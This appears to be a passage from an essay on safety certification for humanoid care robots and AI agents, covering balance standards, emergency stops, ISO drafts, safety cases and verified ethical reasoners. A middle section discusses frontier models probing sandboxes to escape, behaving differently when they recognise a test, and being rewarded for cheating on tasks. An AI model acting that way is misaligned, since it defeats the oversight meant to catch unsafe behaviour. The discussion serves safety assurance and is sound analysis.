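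The usual reliability grades don't fit balance well either. PL and SIL measure dangerous failures per hour, but whether a humanoid stays upright depends on the floor, the load and who bumps into it. A robot that is bumped twice a day and recovers 99 times in 100 will fall about once every 50 days, even with every part in working order. Prather and Keller compare this with the problem that ISO 21448 addresses for cars. Their proposed tests include pushing the robot, making it walk over uneven ground and knocking it over on purpose, but they found no published standard test methods written for humanoids.

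They also describe several things that a humanoid could do when someone presses the emergency stop:

- cut the power at once;
- brake the joints so that it collapses more slowly;
- curl up to endanger a smaller area;
- look around and move to a safe position, if necessary on reserve power;
- stand at all times so that any collapse would be away from people.

The last option is the most attractive because it doesn't depend on anything working after the fault. It is hard to manage in a narrow kitchen with a person on each side, and impossible while the robot is leaning over a bed. The robot can also injure someone while trying to stay upright, for example if it throws out an arm and hits a child.

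Stopping can also be dangerous because somebody depends on the robot. Suppose it has half lifted Ruth out of bed when a sensor fails. If it lets go, she falls. If it freezes, she hangs from its arms until help arrives, and if it carries on, it moves a frail person without knowing exactly where she is. The designers could give it a rule to lower her back onto the bed, but that assumes the bed is still underneath her. The problem is milder for a software agent. If it stops halfway through moving a clinic's patient records, the staff may find some records in the old system, some in the new one, and some in neither.

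### Conflicts that arise during use

The railway authority could decide in advance to keep train doors locked between stations because the considerations hardly vary. Suppose Ruth trips, bruises her knee and asks the robot not to tell anyone. Her daughter, who pays for the robot, has set it to report every fall. The right response depends on how badly Ruth is hurt, whether she is confused, what she agreed to earlier and perhaps how her daughter reacted last time.

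The manufacturer could ask Ruth to choose a policy when she first gets the robot. This is better than leaving the choice to a programmer, and it settles the conflict in advance. But Ruth may not have imagined this situation when she chose, and she may have changed her mind since. A robot that treats her latest wish as final could leave her on the floor with a broken hip because of a moment of confusion, while one that always follows the original policy would not let her keep a bruise private.

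Accountability is equally hard to assign. The daughter owns the robot, Ruth lives with it, the manufacturer wrote the default, and a care service may rely on the reports. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to have thought about it.

### Standards for service robots and balancing robots

Two ISO standards come closest to covering Ruth's robot. One is *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the planned second edition of ISO 13482, which will replace the 2014 edition. It covers personal and commercial service robots and sets requirements based on the conditions of physical contact with people. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, the final draft was registered on 24 July 2025, and ISO still had it in the approval phase in June 2026.

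The 2014 edition gives little guidance on balance. Prather and Keller report that it tells manufacturers to minimise instability and refers them to wheelchair stability tests, which don't cover machines that walk. ISO's summary of the new edition mentions functional safety and contact but not balancing.

*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) does cover robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. BSI, the British standards body, says experts wanted it because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites. But ISO 25785-1 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. Household robots are outside its scope,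 and a note refers readers back to standards such as ISO 13482.

A committee was still reviewing the draft in June 2026. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028.

Manufacturers are moving faster than that. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* gives an industry count of about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to research institutions. 24 Chasa's *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи*, a Bulgarian news report, puts Chinese production at over 40,000 in the first half of 2026 alone. (The first figure excludes consumer robots, so the two are not directly comparable.)

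China has also gone furthest in writing ethics into standards. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* describes a national standard system with a part on safety and ethics. In December 2026, according to 24 Chasa, the industry ministry announced a consultation on a mandatory ethics standard. It would require robots to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on, require users' explicit agreement before any intimate contact, and let users turn off the emotional mode with one touch.

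Designers make these value judgements, and an assessor could check each of them in a few minutes without asking whether the robot understands ethics. The draft would also forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence, which is much harder to check because a robot saying "I missed you" might comfort one person but lead another to cancel plans with friends.

### Does general-purpose AI have a domain?

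In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that the method cannot transfer unchanged to general-purpose AI, because a risk assessment needs a defined operational domain and general-purpose models lack one. She proposes defining one by adapting the operational design domain (ODD) used in automated driving.

Both the probability and the severity of harm depend on how people use the model. Suppose a model gets one number in 1,000 wrong. In a recipe this might spoil a cake, but in a hospital's dosing software it could kill a patient. Testing the model more thoroughly gives a better estimate of its error rate, but estimating the risk also requires knowing how the model will be used.

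A developer could fairly reply that it can assess some extreme harms, such as helping somebody build a weapon, without knowing each customer's use, because they are bad in any setting. But the list of such harms is short and doesn't cover Ruth's tablets. The company that sells her the robot could define a domain and assess the model within it, but it may have bought the model from a supplier that reveals little about the training data and updates the model every few weeks.

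People who want safety cases for AI mostly accept that context matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits the claim in a safety case to safety "in a given context". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published some early sketches of safety cases with a similar limit, adopted from the UK AI Safety Institute. It wrote that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. It also thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and suggested aiming for a checkable argument that ideally puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

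### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying safety cases to training as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

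The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures: developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, confine them to secure, sandboxed test environments, monitor their actions live, and keep records that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, adds that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

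The guidelines cover training but not deployment. That makes the task easier, because a sandbox gives the model something like an operational design domain (ODD). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. Without that access, a model has far fewer ways to hurt anyone, just as a train does on a closed track.

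The comparison with the train is limited because a capable model may look for gaps in its barriers. Passengers occasionally force a platform door, but the train itself never tries to get out. OpenAI tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. If 1,000 such attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 3 in 1,000 per attempt, which still allows up to about 3,000 escapes in a million attempts. The calculation also assumes that the model in training is no better at escaping than the models that tested the sandbox, although training is meant to produce a better model.

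A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas the shuttle's brakes work the same way whether or not an assessor is watching. Volkswagen's software did recognise emissions tests, but its engineers had deliberately designed it to. OpenAI suggests measuring how often models notice that they are in a test, and halting if this happens too often. This addresses the right problem, provided the measurement also detects models that notice a test without showing it.

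The other weakness is that the company's own managers would review the case. IT之家 reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety, would examine it, and that each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the case in their performance reviews. A veto is stronger than advice, but all these people work for the company whose product is awaiting approval. ISO/IEC calls this first-party assessment, which can produce at most a declaration.

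OpenAI has been cautious about going beyond that. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the international standards it wants would not automatically create licences or approval requirements. In December, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. They left enforcement open. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

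### Narrower tasks, physical limits and human decisions

The most reliable response is to narrow the task. A manufacturer could sell Ruth a robot that only unloads the dishwasher and folds laundry. Its engineers could then list the objects, test the grip on each and treat every other request as out of scope. This will disappoint people who wanted a general helper, and a company that has raised money to build one has a strong reason to widen the list. Narrowing also has to change what the machine can do, because if the robot can fetch the tablets and only the manual forbids it, Ruth will ask for them anyway.

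The second option is to impose physical limits that apply whatever the task. A 25 kg robot that is 1.2 m tall would release about 150 joules in a fall instead of 530, though its head would still hit the floor at 21 km/h. Soft covering would also help, but Prather and Keller found that all but two of the companies they looked at use hard metal, carbon fibre or plastic. For software agents, a company can cap spending, block deletion or withhold passwords. Such limits are especially useful because an assessor can verify them without predicting what anyone will ask for.

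Physical limits on a robot don't prevent harm from medication, because even a weak robot can carry a 40 g box of tablets. They also prevent some of the most useful work, since a robot too weak to injure an adult is probably too weak to lift one. Similarly, a software agent that can't send email can't do useful work that requires it.

A third possibility is to have a person make the decisions. The robot could ask Ruth's daughter or a remote operator before it fetches medicine, and an agent could wait for approval before it pays a bill. People would then make the moral judgements, as they do in the metro's control centre. But the metro has trained staff and few emergencies, whereas agents act all day. Suppose an agent asks for approval 25 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Its user will see a harmful request about every 40 days, after approving roughly a thousand others, a task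 as dull as that of Uber's operator in Tempe.

Qi and colleagues observe that people increasingly supervise agents only occasionally. Asking less often keeps the questions meaningful, but the machine then has to choose which actions to ask about, and that choice is already a judgement about what matters. In Ruth's home, the person answering may also be the person at risk. A remote operator would avoid this problem, but a stranger would then be able to see into her bathroom.

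### Adding explicit ethical reasoning

The remaining response is to have the machine weigh the moral considerations itself. In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023) argue that once no human is in charge, the system must take on some moral obligation, and that certification should cover it. They reviewed driving standards from 2016 to 2022, checking among other things whether each one dealt with ethics. One of their examples is a car that warns others about a pedestrian they can't see. A manufacturer could achieve that with an ordinary rule, so the example supports certifying ethical behaviour more than it supports building a machine that reasons about ethics.

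Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues verified the ethical reasoner itself in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). Their agent has explicit beliefs about its situation, a list of possible plans, and an ethical policy, supplied by people, that ranks principles by importance. When every plan breaks some principle, the agent picks the plan whose violations are least serious under that ranking. Because the agent is a small program made of explicit rules, a tool called a model checker can check all its possible states. The researchers proved that, given its beliefs, the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available.

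Suppose the policy for Ruth's fall ranks protecting life above respecting her wishes. If the robot believes she is badly hurt, it calls for help, because staying silent would break the higher principle, but if it believes she has only a bruise, it keeps quiet. Ten yes-or-no beliefs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a computer can check them all in moments, which is a much stronger result than 84% agreement on a benchmark.

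The proof shows only that the robot chooses correctly given its beliefs. If it mistakes a broken hip for a bruise in one fall in 20, it will reason correctly from that mistake and leave Ruth on the floor. The ranking can also be too crude. A strict ranking with no probabilities would let the slightest risk to life outweigh everything else, so the robot would call an ambulance every time Ruth stumbled. People also still have to supply the principles and the plans, so the manufacturer again needs the list of situations that it could not write.

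Unlike a verified program, a language model with a constitution can respond to a situation that nobody listed, but nobody can check all its states. Engineers could combine the two by letting the model describe the scene and suggest plans, and the verified program choose between them. The program would then depend on the model's description, just as the shuttle's monitor depends on its sensors.

### Certifying the reasoner

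Before certifying an ethical reasoner, an assessor would need to know what counts as a right answer. Somebody can check whether there was a pedestrian when testing a pedestrian detector, but for Ruth's request for silence the assessor has only people's opinions. If one person in ten disagrees with the majority on such cases, scores of 95% and 99% for agreement with the majority may both be within the range of reasonable disagreement, and neither can support a claim of one error in 1,000.

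It would be more workable to separate clear cases from contested ones. On clear cases, such as a toddler asking for the tablets, the reasoner would have to meet a strict limit. Showing that it meets a limit of one serious error in 1,000 would again take about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and these would have to be as varied as the cases in real homes. On contested cases, the reasoner could be required to recognise the disagreement and ask a named person. The assessor would then also have to check that someone answers at any hour, including at night.

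The reasoner should also give the same answer when only irrelevant details change. An assessor could reword each request, change the speaker's accent or add a false claim such as "my doctor said it's fine", and see which changes alter the decision. Owners may want to adjust the priorities, and Kusnirakova and Buhnova favour allowing this within limits that reflect public views. The assessor would then have to test every permitted combination of settings.

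An ethical reasoner can also fail by taking too long to decide. In a 2014 experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, a small robot had to keep other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. It could save one, but when two headed for the hole at once, it hesitated so long in 14 of 33 runs that both fell in. A certified reasoner would therefore need a deadline and a default action in case it misses that deadline. Engineers would have to choose the default in advance, using ordinary hazard analysis.
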